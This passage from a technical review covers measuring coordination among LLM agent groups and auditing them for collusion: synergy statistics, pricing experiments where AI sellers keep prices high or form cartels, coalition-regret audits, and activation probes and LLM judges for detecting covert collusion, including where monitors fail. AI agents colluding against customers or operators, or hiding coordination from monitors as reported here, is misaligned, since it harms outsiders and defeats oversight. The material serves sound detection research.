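For the analysis, Riedl expressed each guess as its distance from an equal share of the target and sorted these distances into two bins, low and high. One test takes every pair of agents and estimates the synergy in their current guesses about their joint next guesses. The group's score is the median over all pairs. The other test uses the group's total error, V:

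S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

A positive S means the group's current error predicts its next value better than the agents' separate predictions added together. A negative S is inconclusive, because S subtracts information shared by several agents once for each of them.

In the second test, only 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. Riedl's evidence comes from the pooled results. The combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, and corrected scores were typically above zero with all three prompts. The pairwise test detected synergy in more groups, but the result depended heavily on the analysis.

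| Pairwise synergy | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually significant groups, two bins | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value with three bins, time trends removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| p-value with three bins, independent-agent baseline removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The last two rows lead to opposite conclusions about the same games. Riedl gives more weight to the final row because it removes what agents would do if each followed the feedback independently. This is the better comparison, but a p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence after this many alternative analyses.

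A further measure supports the same conclusion. When the prompt told agents to think about others, the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), but not with the other two prompts. But that prompt also told agents to consider each other's roles and adjust their guesses "to complement the group", so the clearest coordination in the experiment was not fully emergent.

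Success rates also did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, although groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share a goal and contribute different things to it. Tests on four other models gave broadly similar results, but Llama 3.1 8B groups rarely solved the game at all, and all the models tested are now old.

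### Ruling out common causes

Agents' actions can be correlated because something affects all of them. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) makes this point about agents that share a limited resource. If each decides at random, their choices are uncorrelated, but if they reason alike about the same history, they all try to use the resource at once. In the guessing game, the common cause is the feedback, since every agent receives the same "too high" message, which depends on everyone's guesses. Agents that lower their next guess in response can therefore show synergy over time, even if they never consider each other.

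A permutation test compares the real data with shuffled data. The researcher calculates the measure, shuffles the data so as to keep the common cause but break the suspected link between agents, and calculates it again. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B),

where b is the number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005. Subtracting the median shuffled value from the real one also gives a corrected estimate of the effect's size.

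What a synergy test can show depends on how the data are shuffled. One of Riedl's shuffles randomly reassigns the guesses within each round among the agents. The total and the feedback stay the same, so the shuffle preserves anything that affected the whole group in that round and removes only the link between each agent and its guesses. If synergy is higher in the real data than in the shuffled data, it matters who made which guess. That suggests stable roles, but not necessarily interaction, since an agent whose persona makes it always guess low would have the same effect.

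Another of Riedl's shuffles reorders short blocks of rounds, in the same way for all agents, to test whether the order of events matters. But this also scrambles the sequence of feedback, so a group can pass the test just by responding to feedback. Riedl therefore simulated agents that carry out binary search mechanically and removed their behaviour from the data. The table lists this as the independent-agent baseline.

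If the common cause is a shared model or prompt, researchers can use a simpler shuffle, forming artificial groups from agents in different runs, matched by role and round. These agents share the common cause but cannot influence one another. If agents from separate runs picked the branch name "mvp-game-loop" as often as the 18 of 30 in Anthropic's experiment, the common cause would be enough to explain the matching names. This shuffle does not suit the guessing game, because each run has its own feedback.

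### Short records and rival definitions

Estimates of mutual information tend to be too high when there are few observations, because accidental patterns look like real ones. For two unrelated variables with K and M possible values, observed N times, the expected error is roughly

(K − 1)(M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

Two agents with two bins each have four possible joint states in each round. Over 20 transitions, the estimated mutual information between their present and future states would be about 0.32 bits even if the true value were zero. With three bins each, the formula gives 2.3 bits out of a possible 3.2, but the approximation is unreliable at that point, and 20 transitions are far too few. Running more groups without lengthening each record makes the average more precise but does not remove the error, so with hundreds of groups a pure artefact can produce a tiny p-value. Researchers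 need longer records, fewer bins, or a correction such as the one from the permutation test.

Record length can also depend on a group's result. Riedl's games ended when a group succeeded, so failing groups left longer records. When Riedl used only the first ten rounds, the test based on the group's error remained significant only for agents told to think about others (p = 0.028).

Even perfect data would not settle how much synergy there is, because the three equations above contain four unknowns. Someone has to define redundancy first. Suppose a code change goes through only if two reviewers both approve it, and each approves half of all changes independently. One reviewer's vote carries 0.311 bits about the outcome and both votes together carry 0.811. The equations then give

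Syn = 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 + Red = 0.189 + Red.

A common rule sets redundancy to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which makes the synergy 0.5 bits. But the reviewers vote independently, and if that means their votes have no redundancy, the synergy is only 0.189 bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through another definition, which counts only the information someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either vote, and gives a synergy of 0.311 bits. They consider no definition universally preferable, because some of the properties people want from one are incompatible.

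As a robustness check, Riedl used the rule that takes the smaller amount, reasoning that it overestimates redundancy and so makes synergy estimates more conservative. With two agents, overestimating redundancy instead raises the synergy estimate, because in the equation every extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy. The check is still useful as a second definition, but it doesn't guard against overstating synergy.

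Riedl and Rosas recommend trying a second definition that could disagree with the first, and testing the whole analysis on cases with known answers before using it on agents. They also note that the full decomposition is intractable for six or more agents. Researchers who analyze pairs of agents instead will miss any pattern that appears only when three or more are analyzed together.

### Convergence in text

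The cheapest measures need only transcripts. Most use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | The longest run of words two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed | Misses agreement in different words |
| Cosine similarity | How closely two embeddings point in the same direction | Depends on the embedding model |
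| Vendi score | The effective number of distinct meanings in a set of texts | Can count nonsense as variety |
| Intrinsic dimension | The number of independent ways in which embeddings vary | Needs many texts |

These measures often disagree. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models agreed on labels for online comments. They report that shared wording increased over the rounds, cosine similarity rose only slightly overall, and intrinsic dimension fell clearly in the groups of three and five. By contrast, *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (2025) found that cosine distance gave the clearest signal of the measures it compared.

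Two studies of long conversations seem to contradict each other. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents talk without a topic for up to 1,000 rounds and found that their vocabulary kept growing while meaning narrowed. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that wording became more repetitive while similarity of meaning stayed flat or fell.

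Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the two papers measured. Kong and colleagues tracked the cumulative number of different words, which can never fall. *Attractor States* tracked the variety of words within each turn, which can fall while the cumulative number rises. For meaning, Kong and colleagues mainly measured distance from the start of the conversation, but a conversation can stay near its start without successive turns becoming more alike.

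Varied output can be as misleading as similar output. When Kong and colleagues raised the randomness of Phi-4's word choice from the minimum to a very high setting, its vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the diversity of meaning within a run fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model for diversity made separate runs differ more, but mainly because each run degenerated into its own repetitive and often nonsensical text.

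Convergence is also the wrong thing to look for in many tasks. The guessing game rewards agents for differing, and Anthropic's vulnerability hunters specialised. Even where convergence is relevant, it may not come from interaction. Kong and colleagues observed the same early drift and later levelling-off when a single model continued from its own text with no partner. Researchers should therefore run that solo condition for the same number of turns and attribute only the difference in convergence to the group.

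## Auditing behaviour for collusion

Measures of coordination can show that agents act as a group, but an audit for collusion must also show that the coordination does harm. The audit starts by defining collusion, because the definition determines which runs count as positive cases. Published definitions classify even simple cases differently.

### What counts as collusion

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion by who gains and who loses, regardless of secrecy or intent. The agents' strategies are weakly collusive if, compared with a baseline set of strategies for the same game, two or more colluders do better and one or more victims do worse. They are strongly collusive if both they and the baseline strategies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its own strategy alone.

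Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that this definition needs a utility for every agent, and language models may not have consistent ones. They point to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents harmed an outside company without clearly gaining or losing anything. In their definition, a group colludes if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and this leads them all to take an action the operator considers harmful. Ideally, the auditor would show that the agents would have acted differently without the communication. Showing this usually requires rerunning the system, so the version they use requires only a correlation between the communication and the action.

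Suppose two sellers never message each other, but read each other's prices on a public listing and settle on the same high price. Both earn more than they would under competition, so they are weakly collusive by Foxabbott and colleagues' definition if their customers count as victims. But the definition requires victims to be agents in the game, and most simulated markets replace customers with a formula for demand. In those markets, the same behaviour doesn't count as collusion unless the researcher adds customers as players.

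Rose and colleagues' definition includes these sellers, because it counts observing another agent's past actions as communication and treats harm to outsiders as enough. But in a market with public prices every seller observes the others, so the communication requirement excludes almost nobody. An audit therefore needs to establish whether the high prices depend on what the sellers saw, which a researcher can test by hiding the listing in some runs. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also accepts coordination without messages, but requires it to be secret, and price matching on a public board arguably isn't.

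An auditor could therefore report collusion in every run of this market or in none, depending on the definition.

### The pricing audit

Audits for collusion began with markets, because economists can calculate what sellers would earn with and without it. The competitive benchmark is the set of prices at which no seller could raise its profit in a single round by changing its own price. The profit index, which Lee used for language models, places the observed profit between the competitive and monopoly levels. If sellers earn 29 on average, and would earn 20 under competition and 32 under monopoly, the index is

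(29 − 20) / (32 − 20) = 0.75,

so the sellers capture three-quarters of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, applied this index to pairs of Q-learning programs. Each program could charge 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. It kept a table of 3,375 entries, which estimated the long-run value of charging each price after each pair of previous prices. It updated these estimates from the profits it earned, choosing prices at random at first and gradually shifting to those with the highest estimates. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude, but the index ended between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning settings.

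High prices like these need an explanation, because each seller can gain by undercutting the other. With Calvano and colleagues' demand formula, scaled to 100 potential customers, each seller earns about 22 per round at competitive prices and 34 at monopoly prices. If one seller stays at the monopoly price, the other can earn about 41 by undercutting it, which leaves the first with about 20. Undercutting is profitable if the rival doesn't respond. But if the rival responds with just one round of competitive prices, the undercutter loses about 11 in that round, which is more than the 7 it gained.

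Many economists use the word "collusion" only when sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues found this kind of punishment in pricing programs. After a price cut, the programs charged low prices for a limited time and then gradually returned to high ones.

### Ruling out poor play

High prices can also come from sellers that are bad at setting prices. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which programs with no memory, which could not punish anyone, kept prices even higher than programs that could punish. An auditor who looked only at the prices would have called this collusion.

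They ran two controls to rule out this explanation. Removing the programs' memory cut the extra profit to a modest level. Making the programs value future profits much less cut the index from over 0.80 to 0.16, and up to about 0.12 of the remaining 0.16 could arise because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 options. They also calculated each program's best response to its rival's final strategy, which showed that the high prices were not mainly mistakes. At the settings they studied most closely, both programs were playing a best response in about half of the sessions, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of the achievable payoff.

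Each new market needs its own controls, because learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design, as *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) reports. Others doubt that the genuine cases matter in practice. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales too long to matter to a firm. The 2020 experiments support this, since typical settings needed about 850,000 rounds. The paper also argues that the firms would have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which would itself suggest an explicit agreement.

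*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues) shows that pricing strategies containing no explicit threats can form an equilibrium with prices near the monopoly level. An auditor who tests only for retaliation would miss this case, although customers would pay almost as much as under a cartel.

### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the objection about timescales, because they don't have to learn a market from scratch. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first checked that their models could set prices at all. GPT-4 found the best price for a single seller in all three of its runs, and four other models never did. (Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case citing possible harm to consumers.)

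In a later experiment, two GPT-4 sellers competed in a market for 300 rounds per run. The prompt told each seller to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One version repeated the profit goal, while another noted that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Across 21 runs of each version, both led to prices above the competitive benchmark. The version that repeated the profit goal led to higher prices, and to profits close to the monopoly level. In some of its runs, prices exceeded the monopoly level. A well-run cartel would not set prices that high, so poor play may partly explain the results.

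Fish and colleagues looked for punishment by estimating how each seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. With the profit-focused prompt, when the rival's price was higher by 1, the seller's next price was predicted to be higher by 0.10. With the other prompt, the figure was 0.02. This is consistent with rewards and punishments, but the effects are small, and two sellers whose prices drift in the same direction would produce a similar pattern. A more direct test would be to force one seller to cut its price for a round and record the response.

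The single-seller check also doesn't show whether GPT-4 knew how to compete. Fish and colleagues paired it with a Q-learning program that, after so few rounds, was still choosing prices almost at random, and GPT-4 again priced above the competitive benchmark. The most profitable reply to such a rival is also above the benchmark, because the rival often charges high prices. So although a random rival can't collude, pricing above the benchmark isn't necessarily poor play. To judge how well the seller played, the auditor has to compare its price with the most profitable reply.

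In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers with a private channel left very clear evidence of coordination. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market.

The exact price matching among sellers without a channel is harder to interpret because they all had the same wholesale cost. If their goods were identical, competition would also push them towards a single price close to that cost. Copies of one model may also choose the same price without reacting to each other. The level of the matched price would help to distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

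Language models also colluded in other recent experiments. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) studied markets where sellers choose quantities, and found that language models raised prices above the competitive level, by 200% in the most extreme case. Forcing a few dominant sellers to choose their best response to the others disrupted the collusion. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels. The prompt gave profit as the only goal and described the agent as a pure execution algorithm, which may have made price fixing more likely.

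Language models clearly can collude without being told to, but how often they do is much less certain because it varies so much with the prompt and, as Lee's markets showed, with the model.

### Auditing teams that should cooperate

Most teams of agents don't set prices, so they have no competitive benchmark. Colosseum, a framework by Nakamura and colleagues, instead uses the best result the team could have achieved as its benchmark. It describes the team's job as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each decision belongs to one agent and has a limited number of options. Each reward depends on one or more decisions. For example, a reward might fall if two agents take the same software ticket. The team's objective is the sum of the rewards.

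The agents exchange messages for several rounds and then make their decisions. Since no decision has delayed effects, the auditor can calculate, without running the agents again, what any other choice would have earned.

Suppose the best way to divide tickets among four agents is worth 40, and the agents achieve 34. The team's regret is the shortfall of 6, which Colosseum rescales to lie between 0 and 1. Each agent also has its own regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. If agents A and B are the suspected coalition and could not have done better, their average regret is 0. If C could have earned 2 more and D could have earned 4 more, their average is 3. The coalition advantage is the difference between the two averages:

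3 − 0 = 3.

A positive value means that the suspected colluders did better for themselves, relative to their options, than the other agents did.

A separate model, GPT-5.4, reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5. Nakamura and colleagues averaged its scores over three versions of the judging prompt and checked them against human ratings.

Their main test compares teams with and without a private channel for two of the agents. They ran it on 19 models, with ten random seeds and two runs per seed. In one condition the two agents had only their ordinary instructions, and in the other the prompt told them to maximise their joint reward.

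| Change from the control group | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude unprompted, but the count of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence for this. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about 32% of the time. At least 15 would rise only about 1% of the time, so the evidence for instructed collusion is much stronger. Individual models may still collude unprompted, but the count doesn't identify which ones.

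A higher coalition advantage also doesn't necessarily mean harm, since two agents with an extra channel may just coordinate better with each other. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues present as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work. An auditor who counts only harmful coordination as collusion should therefore check that the team's regret rose, or at least that the other agents did worse than in the control group.

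### Messages or outcomes?

Colosseum's two measures, coalition advantage and the judge's score, often disagree. Nakamura and colleagues call it "hidden collusion" when the outcome favours the coalition but the messages look harmless. In "collusion on paper", agents plan to collude in their messages but often don't choose the collusive actions. Across the 19 models, the two measures had a weak negative correlation under both ordinary instructions (−0.24) and collusive ones (−0.14). With so few models, these results are compatible with no relationship, but they don't justify using one measure as a substitute for the other.

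Some plans fail because colluding is difficult. In the software task, coalitions tried to persuade other agents by claiming authority or offering to trade favours. In the worst cases, this multiplied the coalition's own regret by 2.65 and 2.77, because the colluders all went for the same ticket. Misleading advice that sounded helpful worked more consistently.

Other plans fail because the colluders lack power. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of department agents had fewer useful options. When prompted to damage the team even if it hurt themselves, coalitions with the resource agent raised the team's regret from a normal range of 0.04 to 0.09 to between 0.16 and 0.30. An auditor with limited time should start with agents that have this kind of control.

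An auditor who reads only the agents' messages can also miss collusion. In one environment that Rose and colleagues tested, where collusion emerged without instructions, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. This is one reason to look for signs of collusion in the models' activations as well.

Outcomes are better evidence of harm than messages are, but messages better show how the harm came about. High prices could be a mistake, but a written agreement on a minimum price makes that unlikely. When there are no messages to read, auditors have to rely on interventions, such as hiding the listing or forcing a price cut, to find out how the high prices came about.

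Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows which agents might be colluding. Without that knowledge, outcome measures can produce many false alarms. A group of ten agents has 1,013 possible coalitions of two or more, so testing each one at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms on average in a harmless run. The auditor therefore needs a stricter threshold or a reason to suspect particular agents, such as a private channel between them.

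### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest countermeasure is to forbid collusion in the prompt. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a market where two firms choose how much to make of two products, and each firm can make one of them more cheaply. The study looked for market division, in which each firm takes over one product, by measuring how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's sales were. It compared both measures with the competitive outcome and sorted the runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

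The study compared three conditions: no rule, a written prohibition in the prompt, and a rule with enforcement. In the third condition, a simple program checked the firms' output each round and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspensions. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over three models playing against copies of themselves and the three possible mixed pairs.

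| | No rule | Prohibition in the prompt | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion, and its effect varied between models. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. A modest overall benefit remains possible, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in severe collusion ranges from a 20-point reduction to a 9-point increase if the runs are treated as independent.

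Enforcement lowered the average tier for all six combinations of models. Of the 90 runs, 81 involved at least one warning or penalty, so the agents did not generally obey from the start. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that agents respond to consequences more reliably than to prohibitions.

That is plausible, but the enforcement program penalised specialisation and concentration, and the tiers measure the same two things, neither of which is the same as harm to customers. In the game's competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for about 63. In an earlier experiment by Lin and others, which this one replicates, firms often ended up making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The tier system would classify that as severe collusion, but the price would be 57.5, below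 the competitive price, and the profit index would be about zero.

The opposite error is also possible. If each firm made 30 units of each product, both products would sell at the monopoly price of 70, but the market would be in tier 0. Total profits were 16% lower under enforcement than with no rule, but fines may account for part of that drop. Comparing prices across the three conditions would show whether enforcement helped customers or only changed which firm made which product.

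## Detecting collusion from the agents' activations

Colluding agents may leave little trace of an agreement in what they write, and language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. An auditor with access to the models' activations can look for signs of collusion there instead.

This approach began with single models. Goldowsky-Dill and others (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming. Mohsin and Rahman note in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) that such probes catch lying with few false alarms but also react to honest text that discusses deception. Rose and colleagues extended the method to groups by probing every agent and combining the scores.

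The auditor needs activations from every agent. Developers have access to the activations of their own models, and so does anyone who runs a model with public weights, but customers who use a model through a company's interface do not. If a group includes agents from competing companies, nobody may have access to all the agents' activations.

### From runs to scores

The procedure has six steps: generate colluding and honest runs, record the activations, train a probe, score every agent, combine the scores, and set a threshold.

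For the first step, Rose and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in 17 domains, from medical ethics to food safety. In each, a committee of four agents chooses between two options. In one scenario, the committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. In the honest version, all four agents judge the case on its merits. In the collusive version, two agents learn that the hospital's largest donor favours the patient with the weaker medical claim. Their prompts tell them to argue for that patient without revealing why, and they can plan in a private channel before the public discussion.

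A probe can easily learn irrelevant cues, such as a name or a forceful tone. The researchers therefore used the same four names in both versions of a scenario, varied which option was the colluders' target, and told some honest agents to argue aggressively. They kept a collusive run only if both colluders voted for the target and their messages showed coordination, which left 36 of the 50 runs. These are clear examples of collusion, but they exclude failed attempts, which an operator would also want to catch.

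The second step is to record activations. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Rose and colleagues recorded the list at the last token of each agent's public message, because the model computes it using all the earlier text. They used five layers near the middle of each model, such as layers 26 to 30 of the 64 in Qwen3-32B, and averaged their results over them.

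They then trained the probe by logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of the activations that best separates colluders from honest agents. Scaled to length 1, the weights form a direction **d**, and an agent with standardised activations **z** gets the score

s = **z** · **d**.

A higher score means that the agent's activations look more like those of the colluders in the training data.

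The 36 runs provide only 144 examples, half of them colluders, while each layer of Qwen3-32B produces 5,120 numbers per token. With so few examples, a linear probe can usually separate its training data perfectly even if the labels are meaningless, so only its results on unseen runs are informative. For the committees, Rose and colleagues trained on 16 of the 17 domains and tested on the one left out, once for each domain. As a check, they also trained a probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents, and it scored near chance.

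More complicated probes did not help much. On tasks unlike the training data, logistic regression on Qwen3-32B's activations had an average AUROC of 0.81, while a small neural network trained on the same activations had 0.56.

### Five ways to combine the agents

Scoring each agent isn't enough to tell whether the group is colluding. Suppose four agents score 3.1, 2.7, 0.2 and 0.0. Rose and colleagues compared five ways of combining such scores into one number for the group.

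| Method | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | The largest score in the group | 3.1 |
| Gap | The average of the top two scores minus the average of the bottom two | 2.8 |
| Sorted activations | A classifier reads every agent's activations, ordered from the highest scorer to the lowest | Needs the activations |
| Similarity | The average cosine similarity between agents' activations, over all pairs | Needs the activations |
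| Spread | A classifier reads the variance, range, gap and mean of the scores | Reads 1.99, 3.1, 2.8 and 1.5 |

The paper calls these methods Peak Suspicion, Deception Split, Sorted Concatenation, Activation Alignment and the Asymmetry Probe. The two classifiers need a second round of training, in which they learn to separate whole collusive runs from honest ones. Sorted Concatenation sorts the agents so that its classifier can't rely on which agent held which position. For Qwen3-32B, its input would be 20,480 numbers per run, so the researchers compress it to 50 before training.

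The gap has a statistical justification. A likelihood ratio divides the probability of the observed scores if the group is colluding by their probability if it is honest. If the distributions of scores in both cases were known, raising an alarm when this ratio is high would catch the most collusion for any given false-alarm rate. But the auditor doesn't know who is colluding or how much collusion raises the scores, so the generalised likelihood ratio, Λ, replaces these unknowns with the values that best fit the data.

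Assume that the scores are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, and that collusion raises the average score of k of the n agents. The best-fitting coalition is then the k highest scorers, and

log Λ = k(n − k)D² / (2nσ²),

where D is the coalition's average score minus the average of the rest. With two colluders among four agents, this simplifies to D² / (2σ²). If σ is 1, the example gives 2.8² / 2 = 3.92, so the scores are e^3.92, or about 50, times as likely under the best-fitting collusion as under honesty.

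That result is less decisive than it sounds, because the formula uses the scores themselves to select the most suspicious pair. Under the same assumptions, four honest agents would have a gap of at least 2.8 about 1.5% of the time. Limiting false alarms to 1% would require a threshold of 2.93, so this run would not raise an alarm.

The highest score in the example, 3.1, would raise an alarm, because the threshold for 1% false alarms is 2.81 if honest scores average 0. But this method depends on knowing the honest average. If a new task raised every honest agent's score by 1, about 13% of honest groups would exceed the threshold. The gap would not change, because a shift that all the agents share cancels out.

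An auditor who doesn't know the coalition's size can apply the general formula to each possible size and keep the largest result. In the example, a coalition of three gives only 1.5, so a pair fits best. Mohsin and Rahman tested an equivalent statistic on coalitions of one to seven agents.

### Why no method wins everywhere

The best way to combine scores depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows in each agent's score. Suppose a system has 100 agents whose scores, when they are honest, are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This table compares using the highest score with using the average score, when each method is allowed false alarms in 1% of honest groups.

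| Collusion | Caught by highest score | Caught by average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, each scoring 5 higher | 99% | 9% |
| 50 agents, each scoring 1 higher | 16% | Over 99% |

Two extreme scores barely move an average of 100. Fifty slightly raised scores move it a lot, but few of them stand out individually.

Rose and colleagues know of no test that is most powerful for every coalition size and signal strength, and they think none is likely to exist. Their framework, HELIOS, therefore lets the auditor choose the statistic. One alternative is to average the likelihood ratio over all possible coalitions instead of using only the best-fitting one. The auditor then has to choose a weight for each coalition, and a group of four agents has 11 possible coalitions of two or more.

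### Results on new tasks

The committee scenarios are the first tier of a benchmark called NARCBench, and the only one that Rose and colleagues used for training. The second tier has six families of scenarios with a different structure:

- reviewing code that contains a hidden security flaw
- recommending stocks
- building and deploying software
- writing entries for a knowledge base
- preparing a research report
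- covering a news story

Each family has six scenarios, each with a collusive and an honest version, for 72 runs in total. The third tier is a covert-signalling task in which two of four blackjack players secretly share information during 20 games. Another 20 games have only honest players.

The researchers tested four open-weight models from 2024 or 2025. On committees from unseen domains, four of the five methods had an AUROC of 1.00 for every model, and the fifth, similarity, had between 0.91 and 1.00. Performance on the six new families was lower and more uneven.

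| Average AUROC on new families | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Gap | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Sorted activations | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Similarity | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Spread | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The probes generalize to other tasks, at least for the three larger models. There is less evidence for GPT-OSS-20B because it produced no usable collusive runs in three families, where every attempt ended in a refusal or failed the researchers' check.

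Results for single families are noisy, since each has at most six collusive runs, but some of the differences are large. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap had an AUROC of 1.00 in code review and 0.77 in the knowledge-base task. For Qwen3-32B, the AUROC of similarity ranged from 0.28 in software deployment to 0.71 in news coverage. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the method usually ranked collusive runs as less suspicious than honest ones. Collusion therefore seems to make agents' activations more alike in some tasks and less alike in others, and an auditor facing a new task wouldn't know which to expect.

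On the covert-signalling task, the best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 for every model. But an operator has to choose a method before seeing the results. The choice made little difference for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, where all five methods were nearly perfect. For GPT-OSS-20B, however, similarity scored 0.99 and the gap scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

Collusion was harder to detect in larger groups on most tasks. Rose and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen3-32B with eight agents, two of them colluding. On the new families, the AUROC of the highest score fell from 0.84 to 0.51 and that of the gap from 0.88 to 0.58. With more honest agents, it is more likely that one will score high by chance, but under the bell-curve assumptions above this should have lowered the AUROC of the highest score by only a few points. The colluders' activations were probably also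 less distinctive in the larger groups. When four of the eight agents colluded, the best method was sorted activations, with an AUROC of 0.74. Covert signalling remained easy to detect at every coalition size tested, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for all five methods.

In all these experiments, the agents were instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman found that probes trained on such collusion mostly detect the instruction to collude, and Rose and colleagues found that their probes transferred only partly to emergent collusion.

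### What a strict threshold does to the results

Detectors with a high AUROC can still miss many collusive runs when the false-alarm rate must be low, so an AUROC near 1.00 on the committees, or 0.92 on the new families, does not show that a detector is nearly ready to use. On the new families, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B was the gap, which caught only 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

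Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 runs a day, and 10 of them involve collusion. At those rates, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms and catch about four real cases. Its alarms might be useful for deciding which runs to investigate first, but they would be a poor basis for automatically shutting down a group. Combining evidence from repeated interactions could improve on a single check.

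Even the 1% figure is uncertain. The new families include only 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and the threshold depends entirely on the most suspicious-looking honest run. By the rule of three, a detector with no false alarms in 36 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 8%. The covert-signalling task has the same problem. For Llama-3.1-70B, similarity caught every collusive game without a false alarm, but the test included only 20 honest games.

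### Comparison with reading the messages

Probes are worth using only if they find collusion that a reader of the messages would miss. Rose and colleagues gave language-model judges the public messages from the 20 collusive and 20 honest blackjack games that Qwen3-32B produced.

| Judge | Information given | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General instruction to watch for anything suspicious | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
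| Qwen3-32B | Examples from the committees | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General instruction | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from the committees | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and examples of the same kind of collusion | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The messages contained enough information to identify the collusive games, but only a strong judge that knew what to look for could do so reliably. The fairest comparison is with the judges that saw examples from the committees, because the probes had trained on the same scenarios. The better of those judges caught 11 of the 20 games, while the probe methods ranked the collusive games above the honest ones almost perfectly.

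This comparison still favours the probes somewhat. Each judge had to give a verdict on every game, whereas the probes were scored by AUROC, which measures only the ranking and requires no threshold chosen in advance. A threshold set on committee runs might work badly on blackjack, even if the ranking is perfect.

### Looking for departures from normal

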